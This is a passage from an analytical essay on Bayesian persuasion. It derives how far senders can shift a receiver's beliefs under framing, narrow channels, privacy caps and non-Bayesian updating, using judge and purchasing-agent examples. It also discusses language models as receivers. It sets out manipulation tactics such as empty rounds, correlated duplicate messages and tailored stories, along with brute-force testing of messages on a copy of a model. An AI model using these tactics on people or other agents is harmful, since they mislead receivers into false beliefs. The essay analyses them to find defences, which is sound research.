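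### Wording that sets the prior

Dütting and colleagues let the sender influence the receiver's prior, which in the models so far was fixed, whether or not the sender knew it. In their model, the sender first chooses a framing, a piece of wording that stays the same whatever the state is. Each framing gives the receiver a particular prior, and the sender can exploit this mapping but not change it. The sender also commits to a signalling scheme, and the receiver uses Bayes's rule to update the framed prior on the scheme's messages.

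The running example is a clothing brand. Its slogan covers a whole product line, so it carries no information about any one product, but it influences what customers expect. Its discounts vary with each product's quality, so they act as signals.

When a sender can't change its scheme, a tiny change in the receiver's prior can greatly change the receiver's decisions. Suppose 33% of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's investigation incriminates all of them and half of the innocent, and the judge convicts when she is at least 50% sure of guilt. If her prior is 33%, an incriminating result leaves her just under 50% sure, so she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises her prior to 33⅓%, the same result makes her exactly 50% sure, and she convicts about two thirds of all defendants.

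Dütting and colleagues prove that if the fixed scheme has at least one message that can occur in every state, and the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the sender's payoff has such a jump at some prior. A sender that slightly misjudges the effect of its wording may therefore lose all the gain it hoped for.

Finding the best framing for a fixed scheme is also NP-hard, even for a sender that can induce any prior. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within an arbitrarily small error of the best payoff in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision required. The problem is hard because one prior has to work for every message in the scheme, and a prior that makes one message persuasive may make another unpersuasive. This gives little protection to a receiver facing a simple yes-or-no question, because the hardness comes from problems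 with many states, actions and messages. A sender with a manageable list of slogans can also evaluate each one.

The problem becomes easier when the sender can choose the framing and the scheme together. If the judge's prior is 33%, the prosecutor can incriminate slightly fewer than half of the innocent and convict 66% of defendants without any framing. Using framing to raise the judge's prior to 33⅓% adds only half a percentage point. In general, when the sender chooses both, its best payoff changes continuously with the prior, as long as the prior rules out no state, so a small error about the effect of the wording lowers that payoff only slightly.

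Dütting and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal combination in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. The receiver may gain slightly by disobeying the algorithm's recommendations, but the sender can make that gain as small as it likes. If the sender can induce any prior and cares only about the receiver's action, it can find an exact solution in polynomial time.

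If a receiver's prior depends on wording, there is no fixed p from which to calculate p/q. Suppose 20% of components are sound, but the supplier's wording raises the agent's prior from 20% to 30%. If the agent buys whenever it believes a component is at least 50% likely to be sound, it can buy 43% of defective components instead of 25%, and 54% of all components instead of 40%. If the wording raises the prior to 50%, the agent buys every component.

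The same failure can also be described as a mistake in updating. A slogan that is the same for sound and defective components has a likelihood ratio of 1, but an agent that moves from 20% to 30% after reading it has applied a ratio of 1.7. Dütting and colleagues mention that a receiver might do this because it follows a social convention in which such words carry information. If the supplier doesn't follow that convention, the agent makes the familiar error of misjudging how its sender chooses messages.

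How far wording can move a prior has to be tested empirically, and their advertising experiment gives only a first indication. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 estimated what a fashion-conscious customer would believe about a product line after reading a real outdoor brand's slogan and description. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the beliefs the researchers inferred from 55 human participants, and Claude ranked the four product types in the same order as the participants.

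Each model then rewrote the text over several rounds to increase the brand's payoff. Both improved on the original but fell short of what a brand could achieve if it could induce any belief at all. In this search, GPT-5.2 was predicting a customer's beliefs, not buying anything itself, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily framing would sway a model acting as the buyer.

If wording can raise the receiver's prior only to some maximum, the limits still apply with that maximum in place of p, but they are weaker. Wording that multiplies the receiver's prior odds by 1.7 also multiplies the largest share of false claims the receiver can be led to accept by 1.7, up to 100%. At a threshold of 90%, the purchasing agent's limit rises from 2.8% to 4.8% of defective components, so a strict threshold still keeps the damage small.

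## Limits on the message and on the sender's computation

An operator that distrusts a supplier might limit the supplier's sales pitch to a few words, or to a single yes-or-no field, hoping to leave less room for persuasion. The models so far don't show whether this works, because nearly all of them let the sender use as many different messages as it likes. Most also assume that the sender can compute its best scheme.

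### How many bits persuasion takes

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A receiver that gives a claim probability p has an uncertainty, or entropy, of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50% and zero at certainty. The mutual information between the state and the message is the amount by which the message lowers this entropy on average. Because the posteriors average to the prior, it also equals the average divergence of the posterior from the prior, where the divergence of a posterior q from a prior p is

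D(q, p) = q log₂ (q/p) + (1 − q) log₂ [(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The capacity of a channel is the maximum mutual information between its input, chosen by the sender, and its output, seen by the receiver. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, apply this to a sender with commitment. The output depends on the state only through the input, so it cannot carry more information about the state than about the input. The average divergence of the posterior from the prior therefore cannot exceed the capacity. If one channel serves many questions, they share its capacity.

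A companion to the p/q limit follows. Each encounter in which the belief reaches q or higher contributes at least D(q, p) to the average divergence, so for any q above the prior

chance of reaching q or higher ≤ capacity / D(q, p)

Suppose a supplier can send one yes-or-no message per hundred components, or 0.01 bits per component. An agent with a prior of 20% can then reach a belief of 90% for at most 0.6% of components, compared with 22.2% under the p/q limit.

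Channels this narrow are rare, and persuasion takes very little information. The judge's initial belief, a 30% probability of guilt, has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The prosecutor's best scheme raises that probability to 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, in 60% of cases and leaves her certain of innocence, with an entropy of zero, in the rest. It therefore conveys 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28 bits per case. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment by Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii in which 683 people guessed the next character of English texts. Their guesses imply that English carries 1.2 to 1.4 bits per character, so the prosecutor needs less than a quarter of a character per case. His scheme uses only two messages, so a yes-or-no field for each defendant would be enough.

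Capacity matters when a sender has less than it needs. Le Treust and Tomala prove that such a sender's average payoff is at most what concavification gives when the sender may choose only posteriors whose mutual information with the state fits within the capacity. They also prove that a sender facing many independent copies of the same problem can get arbitrarily close to this bound by encoding its messages about all of them together.

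In their example, a firm wants investors to approve its projects. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad, and investors approve one only if they are at least 7/8 sure that it is good. With one yes-or-no message per project, the firm gets 57% of them approved. Now suppose it has only half as many messages as projects. If it uses them on half of the projects, investors approve 29% of the total. If it instead groups the projects in pairs and recommends a pair whenever both are good, and one time in six when only one is, investors approve 33%. By combining a very large number of projects in one long message, the firm approaches 51.9%, which is only about 5 percentage points less than with one message per project.

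The firm saves capacity on the bad news. It still brings the projects it recommends to 7/8, but investors give the others a 9.5% chance of being good instead of zero. The same calculation for a prosecutor who reports on many cases at once gives these limits:

| Capacity per case | Convictions | Belief in guilt after other results | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 bits or more | 60% | 0% | 100% | 43% |
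| 0.1 bits | 42% | 16% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.01 bits | 7% | 28% | 12% | 5% |

Half of the convicted defendants are innocent in every row. Narrowing the channel is a poor substitute for raising the judge's threshold, because it reduces true and false convictions in the same proportion, whereas a stricter threshold reduces only the false ones.

### Few messages for many possibilities

*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) studies senders with only k different messages, such as a loan officer who must report everything they know about a borrower as one of a bank's fixed grades. Each message can be as precise as the sender likes, but the sender can join at most k points on its payoff graph. This restricts the sender only if k is smaller than both the number of states and the number of actions, so a sender with two or more messages is not restricted when persuading a judge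 who chooses between two verdicts.

If the sender's worst possible payoff is zero, adding one message to a scheme with k messages raises the sender's best achievable payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). The proof starts with a scheme that has k + 1 messages and merges the two that contribute least to the sender's payoff. This leaves k messages and loses at most 2/(k + 1) of the payoff. A third message can therefore at most triple the sender's payoff, and an eleventh can add at most about 22%.

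Aybas and Turkel solve one class of problems exactly. Suppose a dealer sells five models of pump, and exactly one suits the purchasing agent's plant. The agent buys a model only if it is at least 80% sure that model is the right one, and the dealer wants to sell a pump, no matter which model. The table compares an agent that considers all five equally likely with one whose priors are 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

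| Messages available | Sales, even prior | Sales, uneven prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The dealer should use its messages to recommend the likeliest models, and send each recommendation often enough in other cases to bring the agent's belief down to 80%. If each model has a prior of 20% and the dealer has two messages, it can use one to recommend a model but needs the other for cases in which the agent won't buy. The agent then buys at most 25% of the time, which is the p/q limit for a single model (20/80). Once the models that the dealer can recommend have a combined prior of 80%, it no longer needs a message for cases without a sale, and the agent always buys.

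Aybas and Turkel prove that, in problems of this kind, a more concentrated prior never lowers the sender's success with a given number of messages. A receiver that already favours one or two answers is easier to steer with a few messages than one that considers many answers equally likely.

Aybas and Turkel see similar behaviour in credit ratings, citing Griffin and Tang's study of 916 collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt). A rating agency gave its top grade to 75.5% of the average deal, although its own model supported only 63.4%. They consider this consistent with a sender that stretches its best category as far as the receiver will accept. But among deals issued before April 2007, only 1.3% of the top-rated portions met the agency's published standard for that grade. In Aybas and Turkel's model, the receiver knows the standard the sender actually uses, so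 the case looks at least as much like a broken commitment as like the stretching they describe.

### Capping every likelihood ratio

Channel capacity limits only the average amount of information conveyed. The rare certificate that raised the purchasing agent's belief from 20% to 96% conveys about 0.004 bits per encounter on average, so even a very narrow channel can carry it. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing information about a database without exposing the people in it, restricts every message separately. Under ε-differential privacy, changing one person's data can change the probability of any message by at most a factor of e^ε.

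Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion*, study senders that have to obey this rule. If the state is a single yes-or-no fact about one person, the rule keeps every likelihood ratio between e^−ε and e^ε. A message can then multiply the receiver's odds by at most e^ε, so the highest posterior it can reach from a prior p is

p e^ε / (1 − p + p e^ε)

With ε = 1, the largest ratio is 2.72. A belief that starts at 20% can rise to at most about 40%, and one that starts at 1% can rise to at most about 2.7%, no matter how rare the message is.

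In an example from Pan and colleagues, a platform wants an advertiser to buy a slot that one web user will see. The advertiser initially puts the chance that the user is in its target group at just under 47.5%, and it buys if that chance reaches 50%. The platform makes a sale 95% of the time without a privacy rule, and never with ε = 0.1. A common relaxation of the rule lets the probability of any set of messages exceed the strict limit by a small amount δ. With ε = 0.095 and δ = 0.01, the platform sells 54% of the time. The contrast is as sharp as possible because the prior is only just low enough for the strict rule to prevent a sale, but the example shows how much persuasion a small exception to the rule can allow.

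The cap also has to cover the whole conversation. If each message has a cap of ε = 0.1 and its own independent noise, fourteen messages together can reach a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the purchasing agent's belief from 20% to 50%. A related problem arises in Le Treust and Tomala's investor example, where the channel flips a quarter of the firm's yes-or-no messages. A single message then has a likelihood ratio of at most 3, so it cannot raise a belief of 50% above 75%, and a firm with only one project cannot get it approved. A firm with many projects and one message per project can spread information about every project over the whole sequence of messages and get 29.8% of the projects approved.

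Protection is much weaker for claims about groups, because the permitted ratio grows with the number of people whose data would have to differ. If a claim depends on the records of 50 people, ε = 0.1 allows a ratio of e⁵, or about 148. The cap also blocks honest evidence, as a narrow channel does. If a supplier could raise the agent's odds by at most a factor of 2.72, it could never sell the agent a sound component.

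### How hard the best message is to find

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) considers a sender that holds a collection of true facts and chooses which to report. The receiver updates on the reported facts without accounting for how the sender chose them. Wojtowicz proves that deciding whether any selection raises the receiver's belief to a given threshold is NP-complete. The sender can quickly check whether a proposed selection reaches the threshold, but unless P = NP, no method quickly finds one that does in every case where one exists.

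Wojtowicz's proof has a gap. It starts from the exact cover problem, which asks whether some of the sets in a collection together contain every element exactly once, but it treats sets with no element common to all of them as if no two overlapped. In the cases it constructs, reporting every fact is optimal for the sender and requires no search.

A different construction shows that the theorem is still true. Suppose each fact rules out some rival explanations for the evidence, but also rules out one of the ways the sender's claim could be true. Suppose also that no fact can remove a certain small doubt, so each reported fact makes the claim less likely relative to that doubt. The sender then needs a small number of facts that together rule out all the serious rivals. Deciding whether a small enough selection exists is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

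The difficulty comes from how facts interact. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the sender only has to report those with a likelihood ratio above 1. Wojtowicz concedes that cherry-picking is often this easy, for example when each fact is a random measurement and the claim is that the average is high.

A sender that commits to a signalling scheme can easily compute the best one if it can list the states. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu write the problem as a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, with one variable for each pair of a state and a recommended action. But a seller with 20 products, each of which may be poor, fair or good, would have to list about 3.5 billion states.

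If the products' qualities are independent and follow the same distribution, the seller can still find its best scheme in polynomial time. If the distributions differ, even calculating the seller's best payoff is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

A seller that will accept less than its best payoff has simpler methods. If n products share a distribution and payoffs are never negative, the seller can label each product "high" or "low" independently, with a 1/n chance of "high". At least one product is then "high" at least 63% of the time, and the buyer picks one of those. Dughmi and Xu prove that this earns the seller at least 63% of its best payoff. For any distribution, a seller that can draw samples from it can get within a chosen margin of the best payoff, provided the buyer follows recommendations worse than its best option by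 no more than that margin.

Stronger hardness results have similar exceptions. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, study a committed sender that can show only the evidence available in the actual state. With n states, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the sender much more than 1/n of its best payoff unless P = NP. But the sender can find its exact optimum efficiently if there is at least one message it can send in every state, and silence can be such a message.

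*Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) proves that restricting the number of messages also makes the general problem hard to approximate within any constant factor. But *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that guarantees a seller with two messages at least 37.5% of its best payoff. The method works if the products are independent and the buyer initially has an outside option at least as good as any of them.

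Worst-case hardness therefore gives a receiver little protection. It means that every efficient method fails on some problems, but the problem a receiver faces may not be one of them. Even in a hard case, the sender needs only a message that moves the receiver past its threshold, and the best message may go far beyond that. A sender with a copy of a language-model receiver can also test thousands of candidate messages on it.

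The hardness of finding arguments can also hurt the receiver. Wojtowicz suggests that it helps explain why people adopt others' arguments even when all the facts are public, since checking an argument is much easier than finding one. A receiver that wants to know whether the same facts would support the opposite conclusion has to search for that argument itself.

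## Receivers that depart from Bayes's rule

A receiver can know exactly how its sender chooses messages and still update its beliefs incorrectly. It may give its prior or the evidence the wrong weight, count a single source several times, or accept the sender's interpretation of the evidence. Economists have modelled each of these mistakes with a sender that knows about it and plans accordingly. Some of the mistakes loosen the limits that Bayes's rule places on how far the sender can shift the receiver's beliefs, and others remove those limits entirely. Whether language models make these mistakes is an empirical question.

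### Wrong weights on the prior and the evidence

A widely used model of misweighting comes from the economist David Grether (1980). In odds form, his rule is

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

The exponent α is the weight on the prior, and β is the weight on the evidence. A Bayesian has α = β = 1. A receiver with α below 1 underweights its prior, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. A receiver with β below 1 underreacts to evidence, and one with β above 1 overreacts.

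*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) shows that concavification still finds the sender's best scheme for a receiver whose updating rule is a systematic distortion, meaning that the receiver's belief after a message depends only on its prior and on the posterior a Bayesian would have reached. The sender can plot its payoff from the receiver's actual action against the Bayesian posterior and find the concave envelope as before. Only the Bayesian posteriors, not the receiver's actual beliefs, must average to the prior.

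Suppose the judge has α = 0.5 and β = 1. Her prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, or 0.43, but she uses the square root, 0.65. An incriminating result with a likelihood ratio of 1.53 then raises her belief in guilt to 50%, while a Bayesian judge would need a ratio of 2.33. On the distorted graph, the prosecutor's payoff jumps at a Bayesian posterior of 39.6% instead of 50%. He can therefore get 0.30/0.396, or 75.8%, of defendants convicted, compared with 60% when the judge is Bayesian.

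This judge reaches the correct verdict in 54% of cases. She would reach it in 70% if she ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone, so a receiver that misweights its prior can do worse by listening, even when it knows the scheme. The table shows how judges with other weights do against a prosecutor who knows those weights.

| Judge | Convictions, one round | Correct verdicts, one round | Convictions, two rounds |
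|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Underuses the prior (α = 0.5, β = 1) | 75.8% | 54.2% | 86.6% |
| Overreacts to evidence (α = 1, β = 2) | 75.8% | 54.2% | 75.8% |
| Underreacts to evidence (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 42.9% | 87.1% | 42.9% |
| Underuses both (α = β = 0.5) | 60% | 70% | 75.8% |

The judge who underreacts does better than the Bayesian, because the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence. But she would also fail to act on honest evidence of moderate strength. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two systematic distortions can be ranked across all persuasion problems if each turns different Bayesian posteriors into different beliefs. The result also covers Bayes's rule, which is therefore not the best defence in every case.

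They also point out that an empty message can change what such a receiver does. An uninformative report raises the belief in guilt of the judge with α = 0.5 from 30% to 39.6%. If her threshold for conviction were 39%, she would acquit without the report and convict after reading it.

### Information spread over several rounds

A Bayesian reaches the same belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. Under Grether's rule, two messages with likelihood ratios L₁ and L₂ that arrive together give

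(prior odds)^α × (L₁ × L₂)^β

If they arrive one after the other, and the receiver uses its belief after the first message as its prior for the second, the result is

(prior odds)^(α²) × L₁^(αβ) × L₂^β

The two expressions always agree only if α = 1. Cripps (2018) calls a rule "divisible" if it gives the same belief either way. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, proves that the receiver's rule is divisible if and only if the sender is indifferent between one round and two in every persuasion problem. The theorem requires technical conditions, such as continuity, and assumes that conclusive evidence leads the receiver to the same belief from any prior. Grether's rule meets these conditions.

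With α = 0.5, the prosecutor's best two-round plan begins with an empty round, which gives the judge no evidence. She still takes the square root of her odds, and her belief moves from 30% to about 40%. She takes the square root again when the prosecutor investigates in the second round, so he can incriminate 81% of innocent defendants and convict 86.6% of all defendants. With two empty rounds first, he convicts 93%, and with four, 98%. Kobayashi shows that the conviction rate approaches 100% as the number of empty rounds grows, whatever the prior, because the judge's belief moves towards 50%, which is her threshold for convicting.

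A test with one message can miss this weakness, as it would for the judge with α = β = 0.5. In one round, her two errors cancel, so the prosecutor does no better against her than against a Bayesian. After an empty round, the errors no longer cancel, and he wins convictions 75.8% of the time.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem if the prosecutor can stop whenever he likes. Suppose a judge with α = 0.5 and β = 1 convicts only if her belief in guilt reaches 90%. The prosecutor uses empty rounds to bring her belief close to 50%, then runs a test that is right 91% of the time. If it incriminates the defendant, her belief reaches 90% and he rests his case. If it exonerates the defendant, her belief falls below 10%, but four more empty rounds bring it back to about 46%, and the prosecutor tests again. Each test incriminates 9% of innocent defendants, so with up to 25 tests he can convict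 about 91% of them. A Bayesian judge with the same threshold would convict at most 4.8%, however many tests she saw.

The judge errs by weakening old evidence along with her prior. Each round takes the square root of her current odds of guilt, which already reflect the earlier evidence, so exonerating results fade and the prosecutor can try again. If she instead applied α once, to her original prior, and weighed the whole record together, rounds without new evidence would not change her belief. The prosecutor could then get her to convict at most 65.5% of innocent defendants at a conviction threshold of 50%, and 7.3% at 90%. A language model processes the whole conversation each time it answers, so it need not carry a running belief forward, but that conversation includes any conclusions it wrote earlier.

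For a receiver with α = 1, the limits survive in a modified form. A series of messages multiplies its odds by the product of their likelihood ratios, raised to the power β. To multiply the odds by k, the sender therefore needs a combined ratio of k^(1/β), and by Ville's inequality a false claim ever produces one with a probability of at most

1 / k^(1/β)

The purchasing agent starts with a belief of 20% and buys at 90%, so k is 36. The supplier can sell it at most one in six defective components if it overreacts with β = 2, and at most one in 36 if it is Bayesian. The supplier gains nothing by sending its information in instalments.

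Receivers that overuse their prior have a different weakness. In the prosecutor example, Kobayashi finds that extra rounds don't help against a judge with α above 1, because an empty round moves her belief further from 50%. But they do help if she convicts only at 90%. With α = 2 and β = 1, a single investigation can incriminate just 2% of innocent defendants. If the prosecutor instead aims for a belief slightly above 50%, he can incriminate 18%, then use empty rounds to square her odds repeatedly until her belief reaches 90%, so the stricter threshold protects her no better than one of 50%.

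### Beliefs that move only part of the way

Many people update their beliefs in the right direction but by less than Bayes's rule requires. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) studies several senders facing this kind of receiver. In its main example, called conservative updating, the receiver's new belief is a weighted average of its old belief and the Bayesian posterior.

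Suppose a judge gives equal weight to her prior and the Bayesian posterior, initially thinks guilt is 25% likely, and convicts at 50%. To bring her to 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence that would bring a Bayesian to 75%, and he can produce such evidence for a third of defendants. If she were Bayesian, he could get half of them convicted.

However, the judge never becomes certain. When the investigation proves a defendant innocent, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty falls only to 12.5%, so the prosecutor can order a second test. Suppose this test incriminates all guilty defendants and one in 49 innocent ones. An incriminating result would raise a Bayesian's belief from 12.5% to 87.5%, so it raises this judge's to 50%. The second test increases the conviction rate from 33.3% to 34.7%, and every additional person convicted is someone the first test proved innocent.

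Azrieli and Das prove a general version of this result for receivers that never rule out any state but eventually accept evidence that the sender keeps repeating. If the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender always wants the same one, the sender gains from extra rounds in every such problem exactly when the receiver's possible beliefs after a message always surround its prior. Conservative updating meets this condition. If all of a scheme's messages could push the receiver the same way, one round may give the sender everything it wants.

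Even with unlimited rounds, the prosecutor can't convict everyone. Azrieli and Das note that when a defendant is innocent, the judge's expected belief in guilt can never rise above its starting value of 25%. Her belief can therefore reach the 50% needed to convict for at most half of innocent defendants, which caps convictions at 62.5% of all defendants.

The odds give a tighter limit. Let w be the weight on the old belief π, and let L be a message's likelihood ratio. The message multiplies the judge's odds by

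[wD + (1 − w)L] / [wD + (1 − w)], where D = 1 − π + πL

This factor is 1 when L is 1, and it rises more and more slowly as L grows. The ratio L averages at most 1 for innocent defendants, so by Jensen's inequality the factor also averages at most 1. The Bayesian limit on false claims therefore also holds for a conservative receiver, over any number of rounds. The prosecutor can convict at most a third of innocent defendants and half of all defendants, as with a Bayesian judge.

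A conservative receiver's beliefs are not guaranteed to average to its prior. Suppose a sender benefits more the higher the receiver's belief is, and the prior is 50%. The sender proves what the state is. If the news is bad, it stops and leaves the receiver at 25%. If the news is good, it repeats the proof until the receiver is almost certain. The average belief rises from 50% to nearly 62.5%. Azrieli and Das found a scheme that reaches 63.5% and proved that no scheme can exceed 75%.

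These gains also depend on how the receiver handles a sequence of messages. If it updates by Bayes's rule after each message and applies its caution only once, at the end, the sender gains nothing from extra rounds.

### One source counted many times

Suppose ten witnesses repeat the same rumour to a judge who thinks guilt is 30% likely. The rumour has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it should raise her belief to 39%. If she treats the witnesses as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 ten times, a factor of about 58, and her belief rises to 96%.

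*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) models a sender that commits to a scheme for producing a set of messages. The receiver knows how reliable each message is on its own but wrongly assumes that the messages are independent once the state is fixed, a mistake called correlation neglect. The paper proves that a sender with enough messages can then induce any belief it wants, even a different one in each state.

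A sender that wants the receiver to hold the same belief in every state needs only to repeat its evidence. If the prosecutor presents m copies of one result, the judge raises that result's likelihood ratio to the power m, which has the same effect as overreacting to a single result with β = m. Each copy can then be weaker evidence of guilt, so the result can incriminate more innocent people. The table gives the largest share of innocent defendants the prosecutor can convict when the prior is 30%.

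| Copies of the result | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 91.9% | 73.8% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 97.0% |

With ten copies, a judge who raises her threshold to 90% still convicts almost three quarters of innocent defendants. Limiting the number of copies she counts would help more. If she recognised that all but two were repeats, the prosecutor could do no better than the second row, however many copies he sent.

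Repeating a message isn't enough for a sender that wants the receiver to believe the opposite of the truth. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely states, A and B, and a receiver that acts on a state once it is at least two thirds sure of it. With one message, such a sender can fool the receiver a third of the time. Sending copies of the message raises this share, but never to one half, because a message that favours A must occur more often in state A than in state B.

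The sender can do better only by making its messages disagree. Suppose it uses ten messages, each correct 60% of the time. When A is true, all ten favour A a third of the time; otherwise, four favour A and six favour B. Each message still favours A 60% of the time, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the receiver sees nothing wrong with any message's error rate. But when the messages split four to six, the receiver is only 31% confident in A, so it acts on B. The sender does the reverse when B is true, and therefore misleads the receiver two thirds of the time.

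A receiver that understood the whole scheme would always learn the truth, because the number of messages favouring A is ten or four only when A is true. The same messages mislead a receiver that counts them as independent votes. A filter for duplicates would not catch the scheme, because the messages contradict one another.

The example also shows why concavification cannot handle correlation neglect, which de Clippel and Zhang place outside their class of systematic distortions. A Bayesian would be certain of A after either pattern, but the neglectful receiver ends up 98% sure of A after one and 31% sure after the other. Its belief therefore depends on more than the prior and the Bayesian posterior.

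As the number of messages grows, each can be almost uninformative, and the sender has more freedom to arrange them. The sender can then produce whatever belief it wants, with probability approaching 1, through a slight imbalance between messages for and against a claim. Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, because the sender has full commitment and may send very many messages, while the receiver notices no correlation among them.

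### Explanations supplied by the sender

A sender may also leave the evidence unchanged and offer an interpretation of it. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a sender that does this by proposing an account of how data visible to both sides came about. The receiver has a default interpretation and switches to the sender's if it makes the data at least as probable as the default does. They call this probability, averaged over the receiver's prior, the interpretation's fit.

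In one of their examples, a broker wants an investor named Pat to buy into a fund that had high returns last year. Pat thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns. The fit of his default interpretation is

0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35%

and it gives the fund a 43% chance of being good. He invests at 50%. If the broker told him that only good funds ever have high returns, the fit would be just 20%, and Pat would reject the story as too good to be true. But the broker can say that all good funds and 18.75% of bad ones have high returns. This story also has a fit of 35%, so Pat accepts it, and his belief rises to 57%.

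No interpretation can take him higher. By Bayes's rule, the posterior under any interpretation is

prior × (probability of the data if the claim is true) / fit

The middle term is at most 1, and the receiver accepts an interpretation only if its fit is at least that of the default, so

posterior ≤ prior / fit of the default interpretation

For Pat, this is 0.20/0.35, or 57%. A story that makes the data unsurprising cannot also make them very informative, so having to fit the data well limits how far a story can move a belief.

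For the purchasing agent that reads a single "passed", the default interpretation has a fit of 42%, so the supplier can raise the agent's confidence that the component is sound to at most 47.6%, which is not enough for a sale. If the component instead passes one test and fails the next, the agent's usual pass rates of 90% for sound components and 30% for defective ones give this pattern a fit of 18.6% and leave the agent 9.7% confident that the component is sound. The supplier then claims that sound components always pass the first test and fail the second, because the first test wears off their coating, and that defective ones never show this pattern. This story has a fit of 20%, so an agent that judges stories only by their fit accepts it and becomes certain that the component is sound.

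The cap disappears once the default interpretation's fit is no higher than the prior. This eventually happens as data accumulate, because any exact sequence of results becomes less probable as it grows. A long record that is open to interpretation therefore gives the sender more freedom if the receiver will consider any interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find the opposite effect for data that the receiver will interpret only in the correct way. With enough such data, no interpretation of the remaining data can sustain a false belief.

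A receiver can be misled even when its default interpretation is correct. In another of their examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who correctly assumes that the success rate was constant across all five, and who initially considers every rate equally likely, estimates the next company's chance of success at 57%. The entrepreneur falsely claims that the rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies are relevant. This raises the estimate to 80%, and the false story fits the record five times better than the true one because the record has a probability of 8.3% under the false story and 1.7% under the true one. If the investor were open to any story, the entrepreneur could raise the estimate to 99%.

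These receivers ignore that the sender chose its story after seeing the data. They also have no prior over interpretations, so a newly invented story starts at no disadvantage to the one they already held. Suppose the purchasing agent instead gave the worn-coating story a prior probability of 1% and averaged the two interpretations by Bayes's rule. Its belief that the component is sound would rise only from 9.7% to 10.6%. If it initially considered the two stories equally likely, its belief would rise to 56%.

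A sender can even supply its stories before the data arrive. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) gives the example of a politician who tells voters before an election both that the system is fair and that it may be rigged. For a voter who expected him to win, the story of a fair election fits best if he wins, and the story of a rigged one fits best if he loses. Either way, the voter grows more confident that the politician is the rightful winner, which could never happen to a Bayesian with a single interpretation.

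The stories limit one another, because one designed for a win must not also be the best explanation of a loss. Aina works out exactly which combinations of beliefs a sender can produce. For a claim with prior p and a test with n possible results, her condition implies that the sender can raise the belief to n × p whatever the result, up to a maximum of 100%. If the agent starts with a 20% belief that a component is sound and the test can only pass or fail, the supplier can raise that belief to 40% either way. It tells one story in which sound components always pass and another in which they always fail, and in each story defective components have a 37.5% chance of getting the same result as sound ones. With five possible results, the supplier can make the agent certain whichever one occurs.

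The supplier can remove the limit by mentioning a result that can never occur. If the agent believes that the test can also come back "inconclusive", the supplier can say in both stories that defective components always produce that result. The stories then don't compete, and the agent becomes certain that the component is sound whether it passes or fails.

Aina assumes at first that the receiver has no interpretation of its own. If the receiver has a default interpretation, Schwartzstein and Sunderam's cap applies again after each result. If the agent's default is its usual pass rates, its belief can reach at most 47.6% after "passed" and 34.5% after "failed". The supplier never makes a sale at a threshold of 50%, but it can still raise the agent's average belief from 20% to 40% without changing the test.

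### Which limits survive

The table uses the earlier example of the judge with a 30% prior. It gives an upper limit on the share of innocent defendants she convicts when the prosecutor can send any number of messages and stop at any time.

| Judge | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 42.9% | 4.8% |
| Conservative | 42.9% | 4.8% |
| Underreacts to evidence (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 18.4% | 0.2% |
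| Overreacts to evidence (α = 1, β = 2) | 65.5% | 21.8% |
| Overuses the prior (α = 2, β = 1) | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Underuses the prior in every round (α below 1) | No limit | No limit |
| Neglects correlation | No limit | No limit |
| Adopts whichever interpretation fits best | No limit once the default's fit is 30% or less | No limit once the default's fit is 30% or less |

The last row assumes a judge who considers any interpretation of the evidence. For her and the judges in the two rows above, a stricter threshold only makes the prosecutor work longer or find a better story. These judges need a different remedy, such as weighing the whole record at once, tracing messages to their sources, or giving each new explanation its own low prior.

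## How language models weigh what they are told

A receiver that ignores its prior beliefs needs different protection from one that counts the same evidence several times, so anyone who uses a language model as the receiver has to find out which mistakes it makes. In theory, a model that has learned to predict text by many kinds of writer should treat a conversation as evidence about which kind it is reading.

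### A mixture of hypotheses

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made this idea precise by writing a model's output distribution as a weighted average of components. If s is the initial share of one component, P₁, and P₂ stands for everything else,

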